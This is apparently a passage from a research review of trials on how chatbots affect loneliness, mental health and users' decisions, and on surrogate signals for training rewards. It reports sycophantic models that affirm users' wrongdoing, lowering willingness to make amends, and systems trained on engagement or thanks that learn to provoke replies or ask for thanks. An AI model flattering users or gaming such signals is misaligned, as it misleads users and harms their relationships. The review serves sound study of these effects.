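The longer break had an estimated effect on loneliness of 0.10 SD, but the p-value of 0.028 implies a plausible range from about 0.01 to 0.19 SD. Two weeks after people were free to use AI again, the difference was 0.16 SD. This doesn't show that the effect grew, because the second estimate is less precise and fewer people answered.

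The other measurements suggest how the break might have reduced loneliness. People in the two-week group saw more people in person and felt better supported, and the gap in time spent socialising widened as the break went on. Their working time did not differ significantly. When asked how their social lives had changed, about 8% described turning to other people for help or company they would have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for a recipe. In an exploratory analysis, more socialising and more satisfying contact in the first week partly accounted for lower loneliness at the end, but participants were not randomly assigned to socialise more.

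The effect was larger for people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, but it was unrelated to how many minutes a day they spent on it. This doesn't fit well with the simple idea that every extra hour with AI takes an hour from friends. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes a bigger part of people's routines over the years.

Uneven drop-out is the main weakness. About 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey of the main study, compared with 74% of the one-day group, perhaps because participants were paid $80 for the longer break and less than $6 for the shorter one. At the later follow-up, the figures were 76% and 66%. If lonely people were more likely to leave the two-week group, or less lonely people were more likely to leave the one-day group, this alone could produce a small difference between the groups. The researchers' estimates for the end of the break were similar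 when they gave more weight to people who resembled those who had left, but this corrects only for characteristics they had measured.

Participants also knew which group they were in, so those who gave up AI for two weeks may have expected to feel more connected and answered accordingly. At the follow-up, the two-week group still reported using AI less, so the later difference may partly reflect continued lower use rather than a lasting effect of the break.

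### Trials that found benefits

Other trials have found clear improvements, mostly in people who were already unwell or very lonely. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, on 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned participants to use Therabot or join a waiting list.

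Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that among Therabot users, depressive symptoms fell by an average of 51%, anxiety symptoms by 31% and concerns related to eating disorders by 19%. These percentages compare users with their own earlier scores. People often join a trial when they feel especially bad, and many would improve somewhat without treatment. If a user's score fell from 20 to 10 while a similar person on the waiting list went from 20 to 16, the user would have improved by 50%, but only 6 of the 10 points would be due to the chatbot.

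Being on a waiting list can also discourage people, which makes any treatment look better by comparison. Still, the comparison is realistic for many people. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), Jacobson says the United States has on average 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. The researchers caution that without a clinician's oversight, such chatbots can become dangerous to people in a crisis.

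In a longer trial in China, Xinyuan Lu and Wan Guo randomly divided 120 severely lonely college students into two groups, as Hedrih (2025) describes in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*. One group used Replika, a companion app that then ran on the GPT-3 model, and the other had access to counselling and mental health events. The Replika group was less lonely after one, three and five months, and also less socially anxious.

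Severely lonely people tend to become less lonely over time, but this would have happened in both groups, so it can't explain the difference between them. The students' expectations might explain it, because they probably guessed which group was supposed to improve. The Replika group also followed a detailed plan that included psychological assessments and regularly describing their feelings. Some of the benefit may have come from following this plan, in which case downloading the app alone would help less.

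*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) found that talking to an AI companion eased loneliness at the time about as much as talking to a person did. This is compatible with Kirk and colleagues' results, because someone can feel better after every conversation for a month and still begin each day feeling the same as before.

### Why the results differ

The trials seem to contradict one another partly because they made different comparisons.

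| Trial | Participants | One group had | Another group had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults | GPT-4o in one mode | GPT-4o in another mode |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults | A relationship-seeking model | A relationship-avoiding version of it |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 adults | A personalised model | A model without personal information |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 regular ChatGPT users | Two weeks without AI | One day without AI |
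| Heinz and colleagues | 210 adults with or at risk of a disorder | Therabot | A waiting list |
| Lu and Guo | 120 severely lonely students | Replika and a plan for using it | Counselling and events |

Trials that compare one chatbot with another can't show whether either is better than no chatbot. Both versions of Kirk and colleagues' model might have helped or harmed people equally. Comparing a chatbot's users with people on a waiting list can show whether the chatbot is better than none, but not which of its replies helped.

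The participants also had different amounts to gain. Someone with average mood has few depressive symptoms to lose. In a sample of the general population, a large benefit to the few who are severely lonely, or serious harm to a few people, might barely change the average.

A chatbot's effect probably also depends on what it replaces. A regular ChatGPT user with colleagues and relatives nearby may ask the chatbot questions they would otherwise have asked one of them. A student with nobody to talk to loses less by talking to Replika, and may gain some practice talking. This would reconcile the results of the deactivation trial and the Replika trial, but nobody has tested it by running both kinds of trial on the same people.

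The system's purpose matters too. Therabot's developers built its training set from established methods of psychotherapy, while Kirk and colleagues studied a general-purpose model and say their results are not about AI trained for therapy. The amount of use also varied, from a few required minutes a day to however much regular users chose. If harm begins only at several hours a day, a trial that requires only five minutes a day will rarely detect it.

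Most of the models are old. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B date from 2024. Only the deactivation and personalisation trials provide much evidence about the assistants of 2026.

### Whether a high dependence score means attachment or addiction

High scores on a dependence questionnaire don't show that someone is attached or addicted in the sense psychologists usually mean. Attachment to a person involves seeking them out under threat and feeling safer when they are there, and addiction involves continued use despite harm. Someone can agree that they would miss a chatbot without being attached or addicted in these senses. Researchers who adapt a questionnaire about partners to software also assume that its items still mean the same thing.

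Kirk and colleagues tried to measure behavior as well as self-reports. At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. Those who said goodbye had reported much more sadness at parting (65.6 versus 35.9 on the 100-point scale), so participants' answers did predict their behavior. But people are polite to machines, and many who had talked to the AI only once also said goodbye, though their odds of doing so were about half as high.

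The researchers also sorted participants into four groups by whether their liking for the AI and their sadness at parting rose or fell. They describe the 23% whose liking fell while their sadness rose as showing signals of dependency. This figure isn't a reliable estimate of how many people became dependent, because random variation in the answers would put some people in each group, and sadness rose mainly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose daily access.

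The difference between versions is more informative, because random ups and downs should affect both equally. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed this pattern. The evidence for that figure is borderline (p = 0.025, one-sided test). The evidence is stronger for relationship-seeking models combined with emotional topics, where one extra person in every 11 showed the pattern.

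If regular users were commonly addicted, taking AI away for two weeks in the deactivation trial should have made many of them feel worse, at least for a while. Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on emotional state. However, everyone in the trial had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those who would have found it hardest.

The objection is right about the labels, but the scores are still useful. If people are randomly assigned to models and one model leaves them sadder when they part from it, that model caused the added sadness, whatever one calls it. A developer who wants to know whether the sadness matters should also measure sleep, work and time with other people.

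### How many people a developer would need

None of these trials compared two ways of answering the same emotional message, such as reassuring the user and asking what they have noticed. Kirk and colleagues came closest by changing the general style of the responses while keeping the model and topics the same. A developer could run a similar trial with two versions of a system that respond differently to people in distress.

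The effects are likely to be small, so a trial needs many participants to detect them. Each group needs about 15.7/*d*² people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations (SD) at the usual 5% threshold. That is roughly 1,600 per group for a difference of 0.10 SD, and 6,300 for 0.05 SD. Asking the same questions before the trial reduces these numbers by about half if the earlier and later answers correlate at 0.7.

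These numbers are large for a university but small for a company with hundreds of millions of users, whose problem is instead getting consent. OpenAI's report on the MIT trial says that users should know about experiments on their emotional well-being and opt in to them. But a trial limited to volunteers may miss the people whose feelings are most at risk.

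## Measuring what users decide afterwards

People who bring a personal problem to an AI often want to know what to do about it, but questionnaires about mood and loneliness don't record what they decide. A man who has quarrelled with his sister might feel much the same a month later whether or not he rang her, yet the call could matter a great deal to both of them. Several recent experiments have looked at decisions directly, though most asked people what they intended to do rather than observing what they did.

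### Four outcomes of a decision

A conversation can affect a decision in four ways, which researchers need to measure separately:

- *Intention* is what the user plans to do when the conversation ends.
- *Action* is what the user then does.
- *Result* is how the action turns out, for the user and for other people.
- *Endorsement* is whether the user still thinks, later on, that they decided well.

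In an invented example, 200 people have each fallen out with a sister. The system gives 100 of them a ready-to-send message listing their complaints and helps the other 100 plan a phone call.

| Reply | Intend to contact her | Do so within a week | Quarrel eases | Glad of their decision a month later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft message | 80 | 70 | 20 | 60 |
| Help planning a call | 60 | 40 | 30 | 50 |

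The draft does better on three of the four outcomes. More people act on it because sending a message is easy, but fewer reconcile with their sisters. Many are still glad they sent it because it convinced them that their sisters were to blame, while some of those who never made the call regret putting it off.

A developer who counted followed advice as a success would choose the draft, which 70% of people used. But people follow advice for reasons that have little to do with its quality, such as it being easy or matching what they already planned to do. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 people chose a pension portfolio. How close their final choice was to the AI's recommendation depended mainly on how close they had been before seeing it. Looking only at the final portfolios would therefore have overstated the AI's influence.

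### Following advice without lasting benefit

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether people act on an AI's personal advice. They had 2,302 UK adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a personal problem with their health, work or relationships, while about one in nine, chosen at random, discussed a hobby or interest. Two to three weeks later, around 95% of participants reported whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

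Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had discussed hobbies. So many in the hobbies group may have said yes because people answer yes to this question fairly readily, or because chatbots suggest many things that are easy to do. The 16-point difference is also hard to interpret because the two groups received different kinds of advice. Comparing only users who discussed problems is cleaner. Among them, the share who said they had followed the advice rose from 73.6% to 77.7% when the researchers gave the chatbot personal information about the user.

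People didn't seem to be much more cautious when more was at stake. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice, and over 60% said so when the advice was consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming. Participants who said right after the conversation that they intended to follow the advice were more likely to report later that they had, so intentions give some information about actions. More surprising advice was also more likely to be followed, which is slight evidence against the idea that people only reported what they had already planned. However, these are correlations, and the same people supplied both answers.

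Following the advice didn't leave people better off than talking about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires on mood, health, sleep, work and social life into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than those who had discussed a hobby. By the follow-up, the difference was −0.02, with a plausible range from −0.07 to 0.04. In every group, around 6–8% of people developed signs of depression or anxiety.

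People who followed the advice had improved more by the follow-up than those who did not, by 0.11 in the group that discussed problems and by 0.17 in the group that talked about hobbies. Because the hobbies group also showed this difference, it is weak evidence that the advice about problems worked. People who follow suggestions may be more ready to change something in their lives, or more inclined to give researchers the answers they seem to want.

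The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether both kinds of conversation helped. It also didn't test bad advice, because a second model checked every message and replaced harmful ones before participants saw them, although only 22 people would have received one otherwise. Three weeks is also a short time to benefit from a career change.

### Sycophantic replies and willingness to make amends

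Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied how people respond when an AI tells them they did nothing wrong, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Readers had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

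They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict taken from the same forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a past conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Everyone then rated how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologising, doing something to make things better or changing some aspect of themselves.

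The table gives the estimated effect of sycophantic replies compared with critical ones, in points on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair | Quality of the reply | Willingness to use the source again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral style (804 people) | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply labelled as human or AI (801) | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
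| Real conflict, live conversation (800) | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

Participants also trusted the source of the sycophantic replies more. Telling them that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not significantly reduce its effect on their judgment of the conflict.

One reason may be that sycophancy is hard to notice. Stanford University (2026) gives the example of a user who had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model never said that the user was right, but it answered that the user's actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants called the sycophantic model objective or fair about as often as the critical one.

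The researchers also looked at letters participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. After a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one. Writing an apology is closer to apologising than ticking a box is, but participants wrote these letters as part of the study, so they don't show that anybody apologised in real life.

The experiments had no neutral condition. The live chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The differences therefore combine the effects of endorsing people and condemning them, and some of the gap may come from people who apologised because the chatbot criticised them. In the live experiment, nobody had independently judged who was at fault, so some participants may have been in the right, and it would have been reasonable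 for them to be more confident and less willing to apologise.

### What the combination means for rewards

The replies that made people less willing to repair a conflict also received higher ratings. The thumbs-up data from real Claude conversations showed a similar pattern, but only as a correlation. Here the researchers assigned the replies at random, so the replies caused the difference in ratings. A developer who trained on those ratings would make sycophantic replies more common, and one who chose the model people said they would use again would also pick the sycophantic one.

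Suppose the developer adds willingness to repair to the reward, with a weight of *w*. On the figures from the live experiment, the sycophantic model's advantage becomes 0.46 − 0.49*w*. The model keeps its advantage unless *w* is above about 0.94, which is almost as much weight as the rating has.

A system could also raise such a reward by persuading everyone to apologise, including someone whose partner bullies them. Willingness to repair works as a measure in the imagined conflicts because thousands of readers could vote on them and the researchers picked cases with a clear verdict. A developer could use similar cases to test a model before release. In a real conversation, the system has heard only one side, so it may be better to ask how the other person would describe the quarrel. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective.

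Asking for ratings later would help only partly, because people who never made the call, or who are now sure they were right, rarely correct their judgment in hindsight.

### Whom people would ask next time

Decisions about whom to confide in affect every later problem. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied these decisions in five experiments with 3,075 people in the United States, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Unlike the *Science* experiments, these included a neutral chatbot that presented several perspectives. A second pass removed any affirming language from its replies.

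In the first experiment, people said they wanted emotional support and recognition of their strengths much more from someone close to them than from an AI. In the second, participants discussed a personal situation with a chatbot and rated the sycophantic version as providing more of both than the neutral one. It was no better at giving practical information. In the third, 592 people named someone they would normally go to for advice, then talked to one of the two chatbots. Those who talked to the sycophantic one expected it to take more effort to make that person understand them (*d* = 0.18, where *d* is the difference in standard deviations) and were more likely to feel they had already talked about the matter enough (*d* = 0.26).

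The fourth experiment lasted three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot or to no chatbot. Those given a chatbot had 12 conversations with it, on topics such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. Each week they said whether they would be more inclined to seek personal advice from their chatbot or from close friends and family.

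Users of the sycophantic chatbot leaned towards it more than users of the neutral chatbot leaned towards theirs, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale (*d* = 0.19), though they still slightly preferred friends and family. The difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks, but it's unclear whether it would grow over a year.

Feeling understood seems to have played a large part in the shift, accounting for 59% of it in a statistical model. The perceived helpfulness of the conversations accounted for 48% and good mood for 34%. Greater certainty did not explain the shift. The percentages add up to more than 100 because the explanations overlap, as someone who feels understood will often find a conversation helpful too. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbots but not the feelings, so the evidence for these explanations is weaker than the evidence for the shift itself.

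Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also less satisfied with their real social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one. They did not report spending less time with other people. They felt only 0.13 points better understood by people than by the AI, compared with 0.56 points for users of the neutral chatbot.

Compared with the neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one did not significantly change how well people felt other humans understood them, how intellectually humble they were, or whether they thought they were better than average. In another experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more or take their perspective less. This suggests that the critical model's condemnation may explain part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found, although the two teams asked different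 questions.

The topics were chosen to involve unwise or unkind plans, where agreement is most likely to do damage, so the effect might be smaller in ordinary use. The group without a chatbot didn't answer the weekly question about advice, so the 0.37-point shift shows what sycophancy added but not whether using a neutral chatbot for three weeks also draws people away from their friends.

Other experiments suggest that an AI needn't be especially sycophantic to change such preferences. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, 70.1% of people who had talked to an AI for five minutes chose an AI for sharing a future emotional experience, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. But the human option was a stranger, whom people are much less likely to choose than a close friend. In the 28-day trial with OpenAI, preferences moved towards AI and away from humans only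 when conversations became personal.

In their last experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbots without labels and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6% of them. Those who picked it tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Offering users a choice of styles is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

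### Decisions with real consequences

A few experiments have recorded actions as they happened. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision. Some participants discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 first, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest decided alone.

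People thought the AI far more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, with differences of more than 0.9 standard deviations. But average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of these differences in donations was significant. The results are compatible with the AI having any effect from lowering donations by about £10 to raising them by about £1, compared with no advice, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect that would matter to a charity.

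The AI affirmed what people wanted to do in 87% of conversations, and the human advisers did so in 47%. Maier and colleagues had criticised earlier comparisons for relying on Reddit, where people expect arguments. Cheng and colleagues say their result also holds when they use paid online workers' judgments for comparison, and the same tendency appeared in this experiment's matched conversations.

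Agreement may also explain why donations hardly moved. An adviser who endorses a plan leaves it in place, so any harm consists of changes for the better that people didn't make. Average donations can't show this without a better adviser for comparison. The model's own stated choices would have been a misleading guide to its advice. When the researchers asked it directly how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity in 20 out of 20 attempts, but in conversation it suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers.

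AI set up to persuade can change people's behaviour. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an AI beat canvassers from a professional fundraising firm at getting people to donate real money. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that talking with a persuasive AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The AI's effects on attitudes and on signing were uncorrelated, which is a reason not to treat a change of opinion as a sign that someone will act.

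### Which findings concern behaviour

| Finding | What the researchers recorded |
|---|---|
| Three-quarters followed personal advice (Luettgau and colleagues) | Action, as users reported it weeks later |
| Less willingness to repair a conflict (Cheng and colleagues) | Intention |
| Greater inclination to ask the chatbot for advice (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Stated preference |
| No change in time spent with others (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Behaviour, as users reported it |
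| No detectable change in donations (Maier and colleagues) | Binding decision about possible winnings |
| More petition signatures (*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*) | Observed action |

The best evidence about behaviour thus comes from donations and petitions, which researchers can observe within minutes. For quarrels and relationships, which matter more here, researchers mostly have people's stated intentions. Self-reports of what people did fall between the two, and researchers could easily make them more reliable. "Did you phone your sister?" leaves less room for a flattering answer than "Did you follow the advice?" Asking people before the conversation what they plan to do, as Maier and colleagues did, also shows how many had already decided.

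### Other people and later years

All these studies asked only the person who used the AI. If a man consulted it about a quarrel with his sister, she might have noticed an insincere apology, or a silence that he doesn't regret. Researchers could invite both people to take part, but many users would not want a relative to know they had consulted a chatbot. The other person's answer also wouldn't show whether the advice was good. A controlling husband may be miserable after his wife leaves, even if she was right to be advised to leave.

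The result of a large decision can take years to become clear. Someone who drops out of a degree may be relieved after three weeks, short of money after a year and content after ten. Instead of waiting, researchers can ask experts to predict the result. Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Gives Advice*, asked people such as teachers, counsellors and fitness coaches to compare AI advice on self-discipline with popular Reddit replies, without telling them which was which. These experts ranked the AI's advice higher, and by a wider margin when they considered long-term benefit. But the researchers did not check what happened to the people who had asked for help, and confident, well-organised advice may look more useful than it proves to be.

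Following users for ten years would provide better evidence, but developers would have replaced the model many times by then. The study could still test a general practice that developers could apply to later models, such as suggesting that users wait a few days before an irreversible step.

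## Which early signals can stand in for later outcomes

Users answer follow-up questions weeks after a conversation, if at all, but a training run needs scores for hundreds of thousands of replies within days. Developers therefore look for a *surrogate*, an early measurement to use in place of the delayed outcome. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) notes that clinical trials often use surrogates too, judging a treatment by a health indicator when the real outcome would take too long to observe. A drug trial might measure blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes.

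### How many people it takes to see the effect of one reply

Surrogates are needed more when effects are small, because small effects take more people to detect. By the 15.7/*d*² formula given earlier, detecting an effect of 0.19 standard deviations, like the one Ibrahim and colleagues found on people's preferred source of advice, takes about 435 people per group, and detecting an effect of 0.05 takes about 6,300.

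A single reply usually has a much smaller effect. Suppose a better way of replying improves well-being by 0.2 standard deviations over a few weeks, and 20 replies contribute equally. Each reply then accounts for 0.01 standard deviations, and detecting that takes about 157,000 people per group. If only one in five users answers the follow-up, the developer has to start with 785,000 people per group to test a single choice between two replies.

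Randomising something larger than a single reply reduces these numbers. Giving each user one of two models is the right comparison for deciding which to release, but the models differ in many ways at once, so the result won't show which difference mattered. Varying one feature of a single model's style, as Kirk and colleagues did with warmth, shows the effect of that feature. Randomising the kind of reply at every turn can also show when each kind works, such as whether a question helps more at the start of a conversation than at the end.

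The next table compares the costs, again assuming 20 replies per user, each with an additive effect of 0.01 standard deviations.

| What chance decides | Effect to detect | People needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| One reply per user | 0.01 | 314,000 |
| Each of a user's 20 replies separately | 0.01 per reply | 15,700 |
| The style of all 20 replies at once | 0.20 | 785 |

Choosing the style separately for each reply gives most users about ten replies of each kind, so users differ little in what they received. Assigning one style per user gives some users 20 replies in a given style and others none, which makes a difference in outcomes much easier to detect.

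### Micro-randomised trials

Health researchers already randomise single messages. In a *micro-randomised trial*, each participant is randomly assigned repeatedly, often hundreds of times. *MCMTC*, a guide to choosing trial designs, recommends this design for measuring effects within the next few hours and a different one for outcomes months later.

Figueroa, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing digital mental health*, ran such a trial with 373 adults over 60 days. Each day, a program randomly chose to send one of six types of supportive text message or no message. Three hours later, participants rated their mood from 1 to 9. No type of message raised the average rating by more than 0.06 points, and the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.92.

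The messages may still have helped. The standard error of each estimate was about 0.055 points, so the trial was likely to detect only effects of about 0.15 points (0.08 standard deviations) or more. By the same calculation, detecting an effect of 0.01 on mood three hours later would require about 24,000 participants for 60 days. Two of the six types of message raised mood when people in poor or fair health received them in the morning, but the researchers examined many combinations of message, time and participant, so this result needs to be tested in a second trial.

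Qian (2025), in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, extends the design to outcomes at the end of a study. Let *Y* be the final outcome. The effect of a message at one decision point is

average *Y* if everyone receives it at that point − average *Y* if nobody does

with all the other messages left to the trial's usual random rule. To estimate this, the researcher compares the final outcomes of people who happened to receive the message at that point with those of people who did not. Each person counts in inverse proportion to the probability of what they received.

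A message's average effect depends on how often the program sends other messages. In one of Qian's examples, messages sent in succession weaken each other. Suppose a message is worth 1 point by itself but loses 0.5 for each neighbouring message. If the program sends a message half the time, the average effect in the middle of the study is 0.5 points, but if it sends one 90% of the time, the effect is only 0.1. A kind of reply that helps when used occasionally may therefore do little once training has made it common.

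Qian applied the method to HeartSteps, a study of phone prompts that encouraged people to be more active. Early prompts affected habits at the end of the study more than later prompts did. If emotional support works similarly, the first conversations could have the largest effect, which a trial of long-standing users would miss.

### What a surrogate has to do

A signal is useful for training only if a policy's effect on the signal predicts its effect on the outcome. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict version of this condition in 1989. As *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) states it, once researchers know a person's pre-treatment characteristics and signal, knowing which treatment the person received must not help predict the outcome.

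Correlation is a much weaker condition. Suppose a developer wants to use a user's "thank you" as a surrogate, and has data on 400 users who asked about an evasive partner. Half have supportive friends and half are isolated. The existing model reassured half of each group and asked the other half a question.

| User | Reply | Users | Said thank you | Improved within a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has friends | Reassurance | 100 | 90 | 60 |
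| Has friends | Question | 100 | 70 | 80 |
| Isolated | Reassurance | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Isolated | Question | 100 | 30 | 40 |

As in the earlier example, 40% of users improve after reassurance and 60% after a question. We also assume that, within each row, users improve at the same rate whether or not they say thank you. Overall, 132 of the 240 users who said thank you improved (55%), compared with 68 of the 160 who didn't (42.5%). Saying thank you predicts improvement because users with friends are more likely both to say it and to improve.

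If the developer now trains the model to earn thanks, it will always reassure users. The share of users who say thank you will rise from 60% to 70%, and the share who improve will fall from 50% to 40%. A forecast from the old data would not have predicted this drop, since it would have estimated that 51% of users improve with a model that always reassures and 49% with one that always asks.

Comparing users in similar circumstances would expose the problem. Among users with friends, 69% of the thankful ones improved, compared with 75% of the rest, and thankful users also improved less often among isolated users. But a transcript often doesn't show whether someone has friends. A stronger correlation wouldn't solve this either, since *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that even a strong correlation doesn't make a signal a good surrogate.

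In the *surrogate paradox*, a treatment can harm people even though it improves the signal and improving the signal is itself good for them. For example, reassurance may lift someone's mood tonight, and the better night's sleep may help them all week. But if the reassurance also removes their reason to talk to their partner, and missing that talk hurts them more than the sleep helps, they end up worse off. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) reviews attempts to find conditions that rule out the paradox, and to work out how many people a treatment might harm while their signal looks good.

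### The surrogate index

A single early measurement is unlikely to capture everything that matters later. The economist Susan Athey and colleagues therefore proposed combining several into a *surrogate index*, which works like this:

1. The developer takes past users whose later outcomes are known and fits a model that predicts the outcome *Y* from early signals *S* and earlier characteristics *X*. The index is μ(*S*, *X*) = E[*Y* | *S*, *X*], the average outcome for people with those values.
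2. In a new experiment, the developer randomly assigns users to two versions of the system and records their early signals.
3. The difference between the two groups' average index is the estimated effect on the later outcome.

The method requires random assignment, Prentice's condition, and a relationship between signals and outcomes that is the same in the new experiment as it was for past users. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that adding signals makes it more plausible that they carry the whole effect, as Prentice's condition requires. But the index can still fail if something unrecorded influences both the signals and the outcome, as friendship did in the table.

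In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used a surrogate index built from 14 days of Netflix data to predict effects at 63 days. Conclusions from the index agreed with the 63-day results about 95% of the time, though some of that agreement probably came from tests in which neither showed an effect. The index missed between a fifth and a third of the changes that the 63-day results would have supported launching.

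Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities agreed on at a workshop. Most thought that changes that look good in the short run are seldom bad in the long run. They also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, which is the short-run version of the outcome itself. For example, this week's usage can be used to predict usage in six months.

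The exceptions are instructive. They tend to involve the quality of content, aggressive attempts to make money, and pricing:

- Facebook stopped using some of its quality measures, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active.
- Facebook also tried sending only relevant notifications. Time spent on the site fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the comparison group.
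- YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classified as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and risen above the comparison group's after three months.

Emotional support may be one of these exceptions, because choosing between comfort and an awkward question is also a choice about quality. Sigerson and colleagues say a similar problem may exist for chatbots, but their evidence comes from feeds, searches and subscriptions.

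Platforms also mostly use early activity or revenue to predict later activity or revenue, not well-being. The well-being equivalent of their simplest surrogate would be last week's well-being questionnaire, not the number of messages someone sent. Even a good predictor of revenue can be a poor target when measured too early. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a surrogate index gave almost the same estimates as actual revenue over 18 months, but choosing whom to target based on revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing approach.

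Training a system to raise an early signal can also make that signal a worse predictor of later outcomes. In one workshop participant's example, a team learns from past experiments that use on day 7 predicts use on day 60. The team could then send everyone a notification every seven days, which would raise day-7 use without affecting the reason it used to predict day-60 use. Similarly, a dialogue system trained to get users to thank it could learn to ask for thanks.

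Developers can use early and late measurements together. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) treats early indicators in recommender systems as imperfect evidence about the delayed outcome rather than a substitute for it. A developer of a dialogue system could likewise keep following up with a sample of users weeks later to ask how they are, and use their answers to correct the early estimates.

### The user's next message

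The earliest available signal is the user's next message. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) used 3.1 million replies by BlenderBot, Meta's social chatbot, and the messages that followed them to train classifiers. These predicted whether a reply would lead to a long message, a cheerful one or any message at all. The researchers then had the chatbot generate 20 candidate replies and used a classifier to select one.

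| Signal used to choose the reply | Lead over the original chatbot, in percentage points | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| The user writes back | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The user writes at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| The user writes at least five words and sounds joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

The gain in preference is the share of comparisons in which paid raters preferred the new reply, minus the share in which they preferred the original. Two quite different signals produced similar gains in preference but opposite changes in friendliness. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot sometimes provoked people into answering. They also couldn't train a working classifier to predict how many more messages a user would send before the conversation ended, since later effects are harder to predict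 from one reply.

In the evasive partner example, the two signals could favour opposite replies. Reassurance might get a short, happy "thanks, that helps", while a question about what the user has noticed might get three worried paragraphs. Neither response from the user shows what will happen next week. Joy is an especially poor target for conversations about grief, where someone may write a long, sad message because the system has finally asked about the person who died. Pang and colleagues warn that avoiding controversy may prevent people from discussing serious matters.

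### Session length and return visits

Longer conversations and return visits are valuable to companies whether or not they help users, so developers have trained on them for years. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes one such effort at Chai, an app where people talk to invented characters. The researchers built reward models to predict what a user would do after a reply. For each reply, a six-billion-parameter chatbot wrote four candidates and the reward model picked one. The researchers assigned each version to separate groups of new users and followed them for 30 days.

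| What the reward model predicts | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
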